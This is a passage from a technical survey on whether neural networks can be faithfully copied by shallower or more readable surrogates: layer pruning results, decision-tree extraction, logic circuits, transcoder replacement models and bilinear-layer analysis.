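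In Pythia-6.9B, an open model with 32 layers, this ratio rose during training from 0.30 to 0.54 for neighbouring pairs, and from 0.02 to 1.40 for groups of six. It rose in all seven models and for every group size from two to six. They then subtracted the joint part from the model as it ran. For groups of three in Pythia-6.9B, this raised perplexity by a factor of 809, whereas subtracting a random vector of the same length doubled it. In Amber-7B, the factors were 1.8 and 1.05.

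High ratios for large groups could partly reflect erratic responses to unfamiliar inputs. For six layers, the joint part is a sum, with alternating signs, of 32 possible updates of the last layer, most of which are responses to vectors the layer never received in training. If the 32 updates were equally long but unrelated, the ratio would still be about 5.7. The damage from deleting the joint part is better evidence that the model depends on it.

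Kim and Lim disagree with Csordás and colleagues less than the titles of their papers suggest. In Pythia-410M, the strong interactions are mostly among early layers, just after the first few. Csordás and colleagues also found that the first half of the network is where layers build on each other. In most of Kim and Lim's models, the results of removing layers were consistent with this. The table shows perplexity after they removed a block of four neighbouring layers without retraining, for the least and most harmful blocks they tried.

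| Model | Layers | Perplexity of the full model | Least harmful block | Most harmful block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 34.7 | 127 (layers 12–15) | 23,694 (layers 3–6) |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 19.3 | 38.8 (layers 26–29) | 8,146 (layers 3–6) |
| OLMo-1B | 16 | 24.4 | 174 (layers 7–10) | 2,866 (layers 1–4) |
| Amber-7B | 32 | 11.0 | 34.8 (layers 7–10) | 49.9 (layers 26–29) |

Removing an eighth of Pythia-6.9B's layers either doubles its perplexity or multiplies it by more than 400, depending on which layers are removed. Amber-7B doesn't collapse in either case, and its late layers matter slightly more than its early ones.

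*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) relates the loss of a shallower model to how the network uses depth. It contrasts compositional assembly, in which layers build increasingly abstract features, with incremental refinement along a smooth path. Under refinement, the loss from taking fewer steps often follows a power law in the number of layers. If it is inversely proportional to depth, as in the paper's title, halving the layers doubles that part of the loss. That increase would be much more gradual than the exponential gaps in the depth-separation theorems.

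### Cutting layers and training again

Removing layers without retraining is a harsh test, because the remaining layers cannot adapt. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of the layers from several models with two to eight billion weights. They then trained each shortened model on answers the full model had written, making it a distilled copy.

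The copies recovered well on tests that only require choosing among given answers. The shortened Llama-3.1-8B kept about 90% of the full model's accuracy on these tests, but only 63% of its performance on tasks that require writing a solution, a summary or a program. Multiple-choice performance also collapses when enough layers are removed. *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions* (2026) links that collapse to a clear transition in how the models represent their decision.

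Maths was especially hard to restore. On GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, the full Llama model solves 79.3%. The shortened model solved 0.9%, which rose to 51.5% after training on the full model's solutions to other problems from the same collection. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the figures were 89.4%, 2.1% and 65.2%. The full Mistral-7B solved 46.1%, and its shortened version solved 11.3% after the same training. Some errors were elementary, as when a shortened model correctly worked out that there were 32 chickens each laying six eggs a day, then multiplied 32 by 6 and got 364.

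Shrestha and colleagues can rule out unsuitable transfer data and a repair method that changes too few weights as reasons for the incomplete recovery, because the transfer problems resembled the test problems and the training could change every weight. But they don't claim that recovery is impossible, and their results don't show that the remaining layers lack the capacity for it.

Lack of capacity is unlikely to explain the shortened models' errors in simple arithmetic. Shrestha and colleagues tested models on questions such as (7 + 5) − 6, which combine three single-digit numbers. Shortening the models reduced average accuracy to 29%, and retraining recovered only part of the loss. Llama, for example, scored 60% before shortening and 50% after retraining. With addition, subtraction and multiplication, there are fewer than 20,000 such questions. A network with billions of weights could store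 all the answers, so it is more likely that retraining didn't find suitable weights or didn't include enough arithmetic.

Much more training doesn't automatically solve the problem. Shrestha and colleagues also tested Minitron, a public version of Llama-3.1-8B whose makers removed half of the layers and then distilled the full model into the rest on about 94 billion tokens. Accuracy on the arithmetic questions fell from 58% in the full model to 13% after the cut, and it didn't recover even after the distillation and a further round of training. On GSM8K, Minitron solved 23.9% of the problems. Its makers report stronger results after additional training on maths, code and instructions, so at least part of the loss came from the training, not from the missing layers.

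None of the experiments that skipped or removed layers used a model close to the strongest ones of late 2026. Csordás and colleagues worked mainly with Llama 3.1 70B, released in 2024. Kim and Lim, like Shrestha and colleagues, removed layers from much smaller models.

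## Decision trees extracted from neural networks

Decision trees are much easier to read than the shallow copies of speech, image and language networks. A small tree can be a very bad copy of a network, and it can be just as bad when the network is shallow as when it is deep.

### A shallow network that no small tree can copy

A depth-2 network with one hidden layer of n ReLU units can compute the parity of n bits, which is whether the number of 1s is odd or even. A decision tree that tests one bit at each node needs 2^n leaves to compute parity exactly, because it must test every bit on every path. If the path to a leaf skips a bit, flipping that bit changes the parity but not the tree's answer, so the leaf is wrong for half of the inputs that reach it. For n = 20, the tree has 1,048,576 leaves, compared with the network's 20 hidden units.

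A tree that is allowed some error still needs many leaves. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf reached after testing all 20 bits covers one input in 1,048,576, and any other leaf is right on only half of the inputs that reach it. A tree with 1,000 leaves therefore agrees with the network on at most 50.05% of inputs, and 90% agreement takes at least 838,861 leaves. This is reading (c), that every small copy has an error above a fixed constant, and it holds here even though the original network has only one hidden layer.

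The obstacle is the kind of test allowed at each node of the tree. If a node can test whether at least m of the 20 bits are 1, for any m, the tree can count the ones in at most five tests and needs only 21 leaves. A circuit of 19 two-input exclusive-or gates, which output 1 when their inputs differ, can also compute the parity of the bits.

The product of pairs is similar. Suppose the original network outputs "yes" only if all 16 pairs of inputs agree. Changing any one of the 32 inputs turns a "yes" into a "no", so a tree that tests single inputs must test all 32 before it outputs "yes", and an exact tree has at least 65,536 "yes" leaves. If the tree can test whether two inputs agree, 17 leaves are enough. Unlike with parity, a tree that always outputs "no" is almost always right.

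A quadratic equation ax² + bx + c = 0 with real coefficients has complex roots when b² is less than 4ac. *On the Limits of Interpretable Machine Learning in Quintic Root Classification* (2026) reports that trained neural networks that received a, b and c classified 99.3% of equations correctly. Decision trees that received only the ratio b²/ac, which somebody had to supply, found a threshold near 4 and made no errors.

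### Trees built by querying the network

Craven and Shavlik called their extraction method TREPAN. It treats the network as a black box that labels any input, so it never runs out of labeled examples, whereas an ordinary tree-growing method has fewer and fewer for each new question. TREPAN builds the tree as follows:

1. It labels the training examples with the network's answers and starts with a single leaf.
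2. It picks the leaf where a new question could help most, measured by the share of inputs that reach the leaf times the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree.
3. If fewer than 1,000 training examples reach that leaf, it makes up more inputs that would reach it and asks the network to label them.
4. It finds the single-feature question that best separates the network's answers, then tries to improve it by adding conditions, which gives questions such as "are at least two of these three conditions true?"
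5. It stops splitting a leaf once nearly all inputs there get the same answer from the network, and stops altogether at 15 questions.

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four tasks. The table compares TREPAN's trees with the networks and with trees that a standard method, C4.5, grew from the correct labels.

| Task | Accuracy of the network | Accuracy of the C4.5 tree | Accuracy of the TREPAN tree | Fidelity of the TREPAN tree | Questions in the TREPAN tree |
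|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 11.8 |
| Promoters in DNA | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 10.0 |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 11.2 |

The trees disagreed with the networks on 4% to 14% of test examples. None of the networks had more than one hidden layer, so depth can't explain the disagreement. The limit of 15 questions and the made-up inputs may each explain some of it. TREPAN draws each feature of these inputs separately from its distribution in the training data, which ignores correlations between features. On the promoter task, the tree agreed with the correct labels more often than with the network it was meant to copy.

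TREPAN can't build the 21-leaf tree for parity, although its counting questions have the right form. It doesn't allow two of them on the same path to share a feature, because generating inputs that satisfy both might be hard. Its search would also have no guidance, since a question about fewer than 20 of the bits gives no information about their parity.

Recent extracted trees are often larger. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) trains trees to copy neural controllers with 50 input features. The trees have about 1,800 leaves with a depth limit of 15 and 4,200 with a limit of 20. A person can still check any single decision by following at most 20 questions, but reading the whole tree is impractical.

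A larger surrogate isn't always more faithful. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, distilled a network that chooses switching actions for a power grid. A tree with 100 leaves chose the network's preferred action in 78.3% of test states. A random forest of 100 trees, with 190,628 nodes in total, did so in 63.3%. The likely reason is the training data, which contained three randomly sampled actions for each state instead of the network's preferred one. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that the forest averaged over these inconsistent labels while the small tree learned the most common action.

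### Soft decision trees

A tree that tests one pixel at a time is a poor match for images. In *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton used questions that take in the whole image. Each inner node has a filter w, with one weight per pixel, and a bias b. An input x goes to the right with probability

p(x) = σ(β(x·w + b)),

where σ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and β controls how sharp the decision is. Each leaf holds a fixed probability for every class, and the tree answers with the leaf that the input is most likely to reach.

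Because the decisions are soft, gradient descent can train all the filters and leaves together. The training targets combine the correct labels with the network's predicted probabilities. A penalty pushes each node towards sending about half of its inputs each way, since otherwise some nodes send nearly everything in one direction and stop learning. The penalty halves with each level of depth, because an even split is less appropriate near the leaves.

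Frosst and Hinton trained a convolutional network on MNIST digits that reached 99.21% test accuracy. A soft tree of depth 8 reached 94.45% when it learned from the labels alone and 96.76% when it also learned from the network. They don't report fidelity, but these accuracies imply that the distilled tree and the network agree on between 95.97% and 97.55% of the test images. A tree that always gave the most common digit would agree with the network on about 11%.

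The tree did much worse on a dataset of capital letters described by simple numerical attributes. An ensemble of networks reached 95.9%, a tree of depth 9 trained on the labels reached 78.0%, and the distilled tree reached 81.0%. The distilled tree must therefore disagree with the ensemble on at least 14.9% of the letters.

Frosst and Hinton attribute the weakness of trees mainly to a shortage of data at the lower nodes, which only a small fraction of the training examples reach. They suggest having the network label many more inputs, as TREPAN does, but don't report an experiment with extra inputs. Their results therefore don't show how well the best soft tree of this size could perform.

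Whether a person can read these trees is also debatable. A full tree of depth 8 has 255 filters, and explaining how it classifies one digit takes eight of them, or 6,272 weights. Viewing the filters as images helps in some cases. In a smaller tree, one node only has to separate 3s from 8s, and its filter detects ink in the two gaps of a 3 that are closed in an 8.

### Logic networks

Logic circuits can be much smaller than trees, as parity shows. Suh and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks*, distilled ordinary networks into such circuits. The first layer compares each numerical input with learned thresholds to produce bits. Each unit in the middle layers applies a logical operation, such as "and", to two bits. The last layer counts the input bits that are 1 for each class, and the circuit predicts the class with the highest count.

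During training, each unit uses a weighted mixture of possible operations and connections, so that gradient descent can adjust the weights. Training alternates between the weights for operations and those for connections, and at the end each unit keeps only the options with the largest weights. The original network affects only the training objective, which rewards the circuit for matching the network's class probabilities as well as the correct labels.

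Suh and Jha tested four versions of the method on 20 datasets, mostly medical and financial tables. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class. The table shows five of the datasets, with the most accurate of the four distilled circuits for each. Size is the number of elementary gate operations needed to process one input.

| Dataset | Accuracy of the network | Accuracy of the circuit without distillation | Accuracy of the distilled circuit | Size of the network | Size of the distilled circuit |
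|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 97.0% | 72.6% | 75.5% | 12.4 million | 28,300 |
| PDAC | 83.7% | 56.4% | 56.8% | 15.3 million | 117,300 |
| Diabetes | 94.9% | 84.3% | 86.1% | 9.7 million | 3,600 |
| Hepatitis C | 98.1% | 91.4% | 95.9% | 9.0 million | 4,700 |
| Heart | 83.8% | 79.7% | 86.6% | 8.1 million | 2,400 |

The circuits are hundreds or thousands of times smaller than the networks. On average, distillation makes little difference to their accuracy. Across the 20 datasets, mean accuracy is 85.5% for the networks, 76.9% for circuits trained on the labels alone, and between 76.4% and 77.9% for the four distillation methods. Choosing the best method for each dataset raises the mean to 79.9%, but this choice uses the test results, so some of the gain is due to chance.

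Suh and Jha don't measure fidelity either. With every class weighted equally, the Letter circuit disagrees with its network on at least 21.5% of inputs. The Heart circuit is more accurate than its network, so it can't be a perfect copy. Suh and Jha attribute the accuracy gap between circuits and networks largely to training, where the gradient weakens as it passes back through the layers. Better circuits of the same size may therefore exist.

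Some of the circuits are small enough to trace by hand. One for hepatitis C uses four of the 12 available measurements and is 93.6% accurate. For one patient, it counted eight points for "disease" and seven for "healthy". Suh and Jha traced the eight points to threshold conditions on three blood measurements.

### Recovering a tree that the network already computes

Extraction methods that only query a network ignore its weights and internal activity. Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, studies how much this extra information helps. His definition of PAC-distillation ("probably approximately correct") involves a class F of original models and a class G of simpler ones. An algorithm receives the original f itself, including its weights, and n random inputs from an unknown distribution. It (ε, δ)-distills F into G if, for every f in F and every distribution, it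 returns a g in G such that

P[g(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε

with probability at least 1 − δ over the random inputs. In the standard definition of PAC learning, the algorithm gets only the labels f(x) for the random inputs.

Boix-Adserà's main example is a network that has learned exactly a decision tree on d bits, with s nodes and depth r. Every path that starts at the root of the tree corresponds to an "and" of conditions, such as "x₃ is 1 and x₇ is 0". His algorithm also assumes that each of these "and" functions is exactly a weighted sum w·φ(x), where φ(x) is the network's internal representation, the list of all its neurons' activations, and the vector w has length at most τ.

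The algorithm searches for the paths one level at a time, starting with the empty path and extending it by every possible condition on one bit. For each candidate, it fits a weighted sum of the activations on random inputs and checks whether the sum predicts the "and" of the path's conditions. It discards the candidates that fail and extends the rest by another condition. The search stays manageable because short weight vectors on activations of limited size can represent only a limited number of different "and" functions. Finally, the algorithm uses dynamic programming to assemble the best tree from the paths it found.

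The number of random inputs grows polynomially in s and 1/ε but only logarithmically in d. The running time is polynomial in d, s, 1/ε, τ, the number of neurons, the largest size of φ(x) and 2^r. The 2^r term makes it exponential in the depth of the tree. If the inputs are uniformly random, the dependence on 2^r disappears, because few inputs reach the deep parts of a small tree and the algorithm can ignore those parts.

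Boix-Adserà tested a simplified version on networks trained to imitate random trees with 100 input bits. For trees of depth 5, the most thorough search tested about 540,000 of the 2.5 billion possible "and" functions. After rounding, the recovered tree matched on 100% of inputs in four of five trials and on 97% in the fifth. This supports the assumption for networks trained on small trees, but he left experiments on real tasks to future work.

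The theorem is about finding a small tree that is known to exist, so it is little help for a network that computes parity, where s is exponential. Boix-Adserà also proves that when perfect distillation from one countable class into another is possible, on the order of log(1/δ)/ε random inputs are enough, however complex the classes are. That is about 300 inputs for 1% error and 95% confidence if the hidden constant is 1. But this result does not bound the running time. If no perfect copy exists, then for some classes no finite number of inputs is enough to come close to the best available copy.

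### Which classifiers have shallow trees at every accuracy

Bressan and colleagues study when an accurate shallow tree exists, whether or not anyone can find it. They take a yes-or-no classifier c and a class H of permitted questions. H must have finite VC dimension, which means its questions can divide only a limited number of points in every possible way. Thresholds on single features and flat boundaries in any direction both meet this condition.

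They call c approximable if, for every distribution of inputs and every ε > 0, some finite tree has an error of at most ε. They call it interpretable if a single function of ε, the same for all distributions, also limits the depth of the tree. The limit only has to hold once ε is small enough, and how small may depend on the distribution. They prove that exactly one of three cases holds for every c and H:

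1. c is not approximable.
2. c is approximable but not interpretable.
3. There is a constant κ, which depends only on c and H, such that for every distribution and every ε > 0, a tree of depth at most κ has an error of at most ε.

By the theorem, if any limit on depth works for all distributions, then a constant limit works too. This rules out intermediate cases in which the depth grows slowly as the error shrinks.

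The proof starts from a much weaker property. Suppose that for every distribution, some tree of depth d is right slightly more often than a coin toss, say on 51% of inputs. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, for any finite set of inputs, some random mixture of these trees is then right at least 51% of the time on each individual input. A majority vote of enough trees from the mixture is right on every input in the set, and the number of trees doesn't depend on the size of the set. Attaching a copy of the second tree to each leaf of the first, and so on, turns the vote into a single tree of constant depth. A large enough finite set then represents the whole distribution to within ε.

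If no such d exists, c falls under case 1 or 2. Then, for any depth, there is a distribution on which every tree of that depth is barely more accurate than random guessing.

Even a network with no hidden layer can be in case 2. For example, suppose the network answers "yes" when x₁ + x₂ > 0, and the tree tests one input at a time. The test points are 100,000 pairs spread along the boundary, each with one point just above it and the other directly below, close enough together that no two pairs overlap in x₂. A threshold on x₁ can't separate the two points of a pair, and a threshold on x₂ separates at most one pair. A tree of depth 10 has at most 1,023 thresholds, so it gives both points the same answer in nearly every pair and is wrong on at least 49.4% of the points.

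If questions can instead use flat boundaries in any direction, every ReLU network with a yes-or-no output is in case 3, however deep it is. The tree first tests which units in the first layer are on. Once these are fixed, the inputs to the second layer are weighted sums of the original inputs, so the tree can test the second layer's units in the same way, and so on. A network with m hidden units is therefore exactly equivalent to a tree of depth at most m + 1. For the sawtooth with 20 nested tents, the tree needs at most 41 questions, while a shallow ReLU network needs more than a million units to copy the sawtooth exactly.

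But κ limits only the depth of the tree, which may have up to 2^κ leaves. The parity of 20 bits is in case 3 with κ = 20 if the tree tests single bits, since no tree on 20 bits has to be deeper than that. The theorem also allows a different tree for each distribution and each ε. In one of Bressan and colleagues' examples, the task is to tell 0 from the positive whole numbers using only questions of the form "is x between 1 and n?" A single question with a large enough n achieves any desired accuracy, but no tree is exact, because some numbers are larger than every n in the tree.

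### Finding the smallest tree

Even if a small tree exists, finding it can be hard. In *Properly Learning Decision Trees with Queries Is NP-Hard*, Koch, Strassle and Tan (2023) prove that if some tree with s leaves computes a function exactly, finding a tree of that size with a small constant error is NP-hard for arbitrary distributions. The problem stays hard even if the algorithm can query the function on any input or receives a complete description of the function and the distribution. So access to a network's weights doesn't make the problem easy in general. Boix-Adserà's algorithm avoids this obstacle by making an assumption about activations, but it still takes time exponential in the depth for arbitrary distributions.

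The proof turns a graph into a function with one input bit for each vertex. The function returns 1 if exactly two bits are 1 and an edge joins their vertices. Its smallest decision tree is larger when it takes more vertices to touch every edge of the graph, and finding the minimum number of such vertices is NP-hard. Koch and colleagues modify the function so that this number has a clear effect on the size of the tree.

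*Superconstant Inapproximability of Decision Tree Learning* (Koch, Strassle and Tan, 2024) extends the result to trees within a constant factor of the smallest size, s. For any constant C, such as 100, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find an accurate tree with at most C·s leaves, unless NP = RP, meaning that every NP problem has a fast randomized algorithm. The proof starts from a small gap in tree size and widens it by taking the parity of several copies of the function. A small tree exists by construction in these hard cases, so an extraction method's failure to find one isn't evidence that none exists.

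Some stronger hardness results assumed the exponential-time hypothesis, which OpenAI refuted in October 2026. Under this hypothesis, every algorithm for the logic problem 3-SAT takes time at least 2^(cn) on n variables, for some c > 0. OpenAI's algorithm takes time 2^(O(n·log log n/√log n)), up to a polynomial factor. *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Decision Tree Learning and Testing* (2022) relies on a randomized version of the hypothesis for its lower bounds, so its argument no longer establishes them. The bounds could still be true. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) makes the general point that the failure of the hypothesis doesn't make its consequences false.

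The refutation doesn't affect the two NP-hardness theorems or a stronger version of the 2024 result. That version assumes only that no randomized algorithm solves SAT in quasipolynomial time, meaning 2 raised to a fixed power of log n, and the new algorithm is much slower than that. Under this assumption, it is also hard to find a tree within a factor of 2^((log s)^γ) of the smallest, for any constant γ < 1.

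For uniformly random input bits, there is a much faster algorithm that only queries the network. According to *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026), it takes time polynomial in n multiplied by

(s/ε)^(O(log((log s)/ε))),

and returns a tree with s leaves whose error is within ε of the best such tree. It works even if no small tree matches the network exactly. This is close to polynomial, but for 100 leaves and ε = 0.1 the factor is about 10^18 if the hidden constant is 1.

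These are worst-case guarantees, and NP-hard problems are often solvable in practice. Vidal and Ferry report that leading solvers for one broad class of such optimization problems have become a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s, through better algorithms and hardware.

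## Surrogates that keep the depth of the original

A readable surrogate can keep every layer of the original network and simplify what happens inside each one. The depth-separation theorems put no lower bound on the error of such a surrogate, because it has as many layers as the network it copies, so any inaccuracy must have a cause other than missing depth.

### Replacement models for transformers

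Each transformer layer contains a network with one hidden layer, called an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Its hidden units, called neurons, often seem to respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaced the MLPs of language models made by Anthropic with transcoders. A transcoder also has one hidden layer, but a much wider one in which nearly all units are off at any moment. The researchers call these units features, and many of them respond to one recognizable thing, such as the word "digital".

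Their version is a cross-layer transcoder. Let x_ℓ be the vector that the features of layer ℓ read, and y_ℓ the output of that layer's MLP. The feature activations are

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ),

where E_ℓ is a matrix of weights, and JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise returns 0. Features can contribute to the output of their own layer's MLP and of every later one, so the reconstruction of y_ℓ is

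ŷ_ℓ = D_{1→ℓ} a₁ + D_{2→ℓ} a₂ + … + D_{ℓ→ℓ} a_ℓ,

where each D is another matrix of weights. Training minimizes the squared difference between ŷ_ℓ and y_ℓ, summed over the layers, plus a penalty for active features. As in Vidal and Ferry's general recipe, one term measures error and the other measures complexity.

The largest transcoder for an 18-layer model has 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. Its reconstruction error, averaged over layers, is about 11.5%. For the larger Claude 3.5 Haiku, a transcoder with 30 million features has 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%.

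The replacement model keeps the original's attention layers and replaces each y_ℓ with ŷ_ℓ. For the 18-layer model, the replacement and the original agree on the most likely next token 50% of the time. Ameisen and colleagues measured this only on tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the figure excludes the easy tokens that make up much of ordinary text.

Errors that build up across layers are a likely cause of the other 50%, which missing layers can't explain. The transcoder learns from vectors inside the original model, but when the replacement model runs, each layer receives vectors that earlier errors have already altered. As a rough illustration, if replacing each of the 18-layer model's 17 MLPs had an independent 4% chance of changing the final token, the two models would agree only 50% of the time. A surrogate can therefore be fairly accurate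 at every layer and still be inaccurate overall. Agreement improved as the researchers added features, so 50% isn't a fixed limit.

An earlier estimate concerns sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a vector from a few active features instead of predicting an MLP's output. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, calculated that replacing the vectors at a single layer with reconstructions from one of the best autoencoders of the time usually made the language model as weak as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Bushnaq notes that papers tend to report this damage on a linear scale, which makes it look small.

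### Exact on a single prompt

Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model to study a particular prompt. It reuses the attention patterns and normalization factors that the original computed on that prompt, and adds back the difference between y_ℓ and ŷ_ℓ as an error term at every layer and token. Its output then matches the original's exactly.

The error terms guarantee this match, so it is not evidence of fidelity. Even a transcoder whose features were all zero would match exactly, because the error terms would supply every MLP output. A useful measure of fidelity is how much of the output the features account for.

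The researchers use an attribution graph to trace what influences the output. Its nodes are the words of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs, and its edges show how much each node adds to later ones. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so influence can't be traced back past them. In one example graph, 61% of the influence on the output can be traced back through features to the prompt, and the other 39% starts at error nodes. With ordinary transcoders, whose features write only to their own layer, 37% can be traced to the prompt.

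The errors can be much worse on unusual inputs. When a prompt asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in scrambled capital letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The model refused, but the graph couldn't show what in the prompt had led to the refusal.

A full graph can have millions of edges, so the researchers remove the nodes with the least influence. The table shows the effect for one prompt that asks for an acronym. Completeness is roughly the share of the nodes' important inputs that the graph explains, counting removed nodes as errors.

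| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 87% |
| 137 | 83% |
| 55 | 70% |
| 27 | 58% |

Here the trade-off between size and fidelity is gradual. However, the table covers only one prompt, and each new prompt requires a new graph. The transcoder's weights apply to all prompts, but Ameisen and colleagues found most connections between features hard to interpret, partly because many large weights connect features that are never active together.

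The graphs also don't explain attention. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally", and the graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally". It leaves out the interesting step, in which an attention head finds the word that followed "Aunt" before. The local replacement model copies the attention pattern from the original, so its output is right even though it doesn't explain how the pattern arose.

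### Matching outputs without matching mechanisms

Even a replacement model with no errors could reach the same outputs in a different way. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by changing features and comparing the effects in the local replacement model and the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), with a normalized squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over further layers, especially in the size of the effects. The exact match on the unchanged prompt is therefore weak evidence that the two models respond to changes in the same way.

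Part of the mismatch may come from the way cross-layer transcoders shorten the computation. For an analogy between capital cities and countries, the graph from ordinary transcoders contained a chain of seven features that all stood for Copenhagen. The cross-layer version replaced the chain with features in the first layer that write directly to many later layers. The average path length was 3.7 steps in the ordinary graph and 2.3 in the cross-layer one.

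This makes the graph easier to read. But the ordinary transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other from layer to layer, which the cross-layer graph does not show. If the original works that way, the simpler graph misrepresents the mechanism. So the surrogate has as many layers as the original, but it is readable partly because it uses fewer of them in sequence.

### Complete accounts and the original's own neurons

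Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organizations have since replicated and extended the work on attribution graphs, according to Neuronpedia, a platform for interpretability research. But two of the leading teams have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems with more direct uses.

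Anthropic's team followed a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says the team historically aimed to fully understand a network's mechanisms by splitting it into interpretable parts, but now favours work that could help AI safety within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey reports that complete accounts have been hard to obtain, whereas methods that translate a model's internal activity into text have been more successful. The team also changed its priorities because it needed to investigate misbehaviour in current models. Its members spent years on the earlier project, so their experience is evidence of how difficult that project is, but not of whether a faithful and readable surrogate exists.

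Another option is to use no surrogate. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata (2026) argues that the neurons of modern networks are readable as they are. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

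Cammarata attributes much of the apparent confusion to neurons that branch into related meanings as they learn. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and then also responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last of these might conclude that the neuron responded to two unrelated things.

If Cammarata is right, researchers can study the original network directly without losing any fidelity. However, his figures are rough and depend on what counts as one job and how weak an activation must be to be ignored. Even if researchers know what each neuron responds to, they may still not know how a very large number of neurons combine to produce an answer.

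Removing most of the activity on a given input may make this easier. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) cites a Goodfire result on models that send each token through a few of many MLPs. Dropping the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised loss by only 2.9%. If the loss were 2 nats per token, that rise would increase perplexity by about 6%. Removing four neighbouring layers did far more damage in Kim and Lim's experiments. But the neurons that remain may differ between inputs, so the result doesn't provide one small network that works for every input.

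### A bilinear layer as a tensor

Another approach is to build networks whose weights are easier to analyse from the start. A bilinear layer computes two weighted sums for each hidden unit and multiplies them, instead of passing one sum through a ReLU. Its output is

P((Wx) ⊙ (Vx)),

where W, V and P are matrices and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each output is a weighted sum of products of two inputs. The coefficients form a tensor of order 3, with one index for the output and two for the inputs, and each hidden unit contributes one rank-1 term to a CP decomposition of it.

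Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, analyse this tensor one output at a time. Fixing the output leaves a matrix of coefficients for pairs of inputs. Take a layer with two inputs and a single hidden unit, which computes

f(x) = (2x₁ + x₂)(x₁ + 2x₂) = 2x₁² + 5x₁x₂ + 2x₂².

Multiplying the two weight vectors gives the matrix with rows (2, 4) and (1, 2). The entries 4 and 1 both multiply x₁x₂, so only their sum matters, and replacing each by 2.5 leaves the function unchanged. The matrix with rows (2, 2.5) and (2.5, 2) is symmetric, so it has perpendicular eigenvectors, which are directions that the matrix only stretches or flips. They are (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue 4.5, and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue −0.5. The function is therefore

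f(x) = 4.5·((x₁ + x₂)/√2)² − 0.5·((x₁ − x₂)/√2)².

The layer's output depends mainly on how large the sum of its inputs is, with a small correction for their difference. If the inputs are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, replacing the correction with its average gives a loss of 1.2% relative to the best constant. As with singular values, the sizes of the dropped eigenvalues determine the loss.

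Pearce and colleagues applied this method to a network with one bilinear layer that classifies handwritten digits. Each digit has 512 eigenvectors, but keeping only a few of them lowered accuracy by 0.01%. The most important eigenvectors often resemble parts of a digit when displayed as images. For a 5, the first two detect the horizontal stroke at the top in different positions, and the next two detect the bottom segment. Networks trained from different random starts had similar top eigenvectors.

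The method was less exact for language models. In deeper networks it needs a list of meaningful output directions, which Pearce and colleagues took from sparse autoencoders, so the analysis again depends on a surrogate trained on data. One circuit they chose as an example reverses the sentiment of the word after "not". An approximation using its top two eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's true activation. For most features, two eigenvectors gave a correlation above 0.75 on inputs where the feature was active, though a correlation of 0.75 accounts for only 56% of the variance.

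### Deep stacks as trees of small tensors

Each added bilinear layer doubles the degree of the polynomial the network computes, so with five layers every output is a polynomial of degree 32. With ten inputs, the full coefficient tensor for one output has 10^32 entries, but a network with ten values between layers and 20 hidden units per layer has only 3,000 weights. The network stores the large tensor as a tree of small ones, much like a Hierarchical Tucker decomposition, except that all the tensors at the same level are identical.

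Some properties of the large tensor can be computed from the small ones without writing it out. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, use this to compare two networks from their weights alone. Their measure, tensor similarity, is meant to equal

sim(f, g) = E[f(x)·g(x)] / √(E[f(x)²]·E[g(x)²])

for a network with one output, where the inputs x are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It ranges from −1 to 1, and it is 1 only if one network's output is a positive multiple of the other's. If the copy may be rescaled, its loss relative to always answering zero is 1 − sim², so a similarity of 0.95 means a loss of about 10%.

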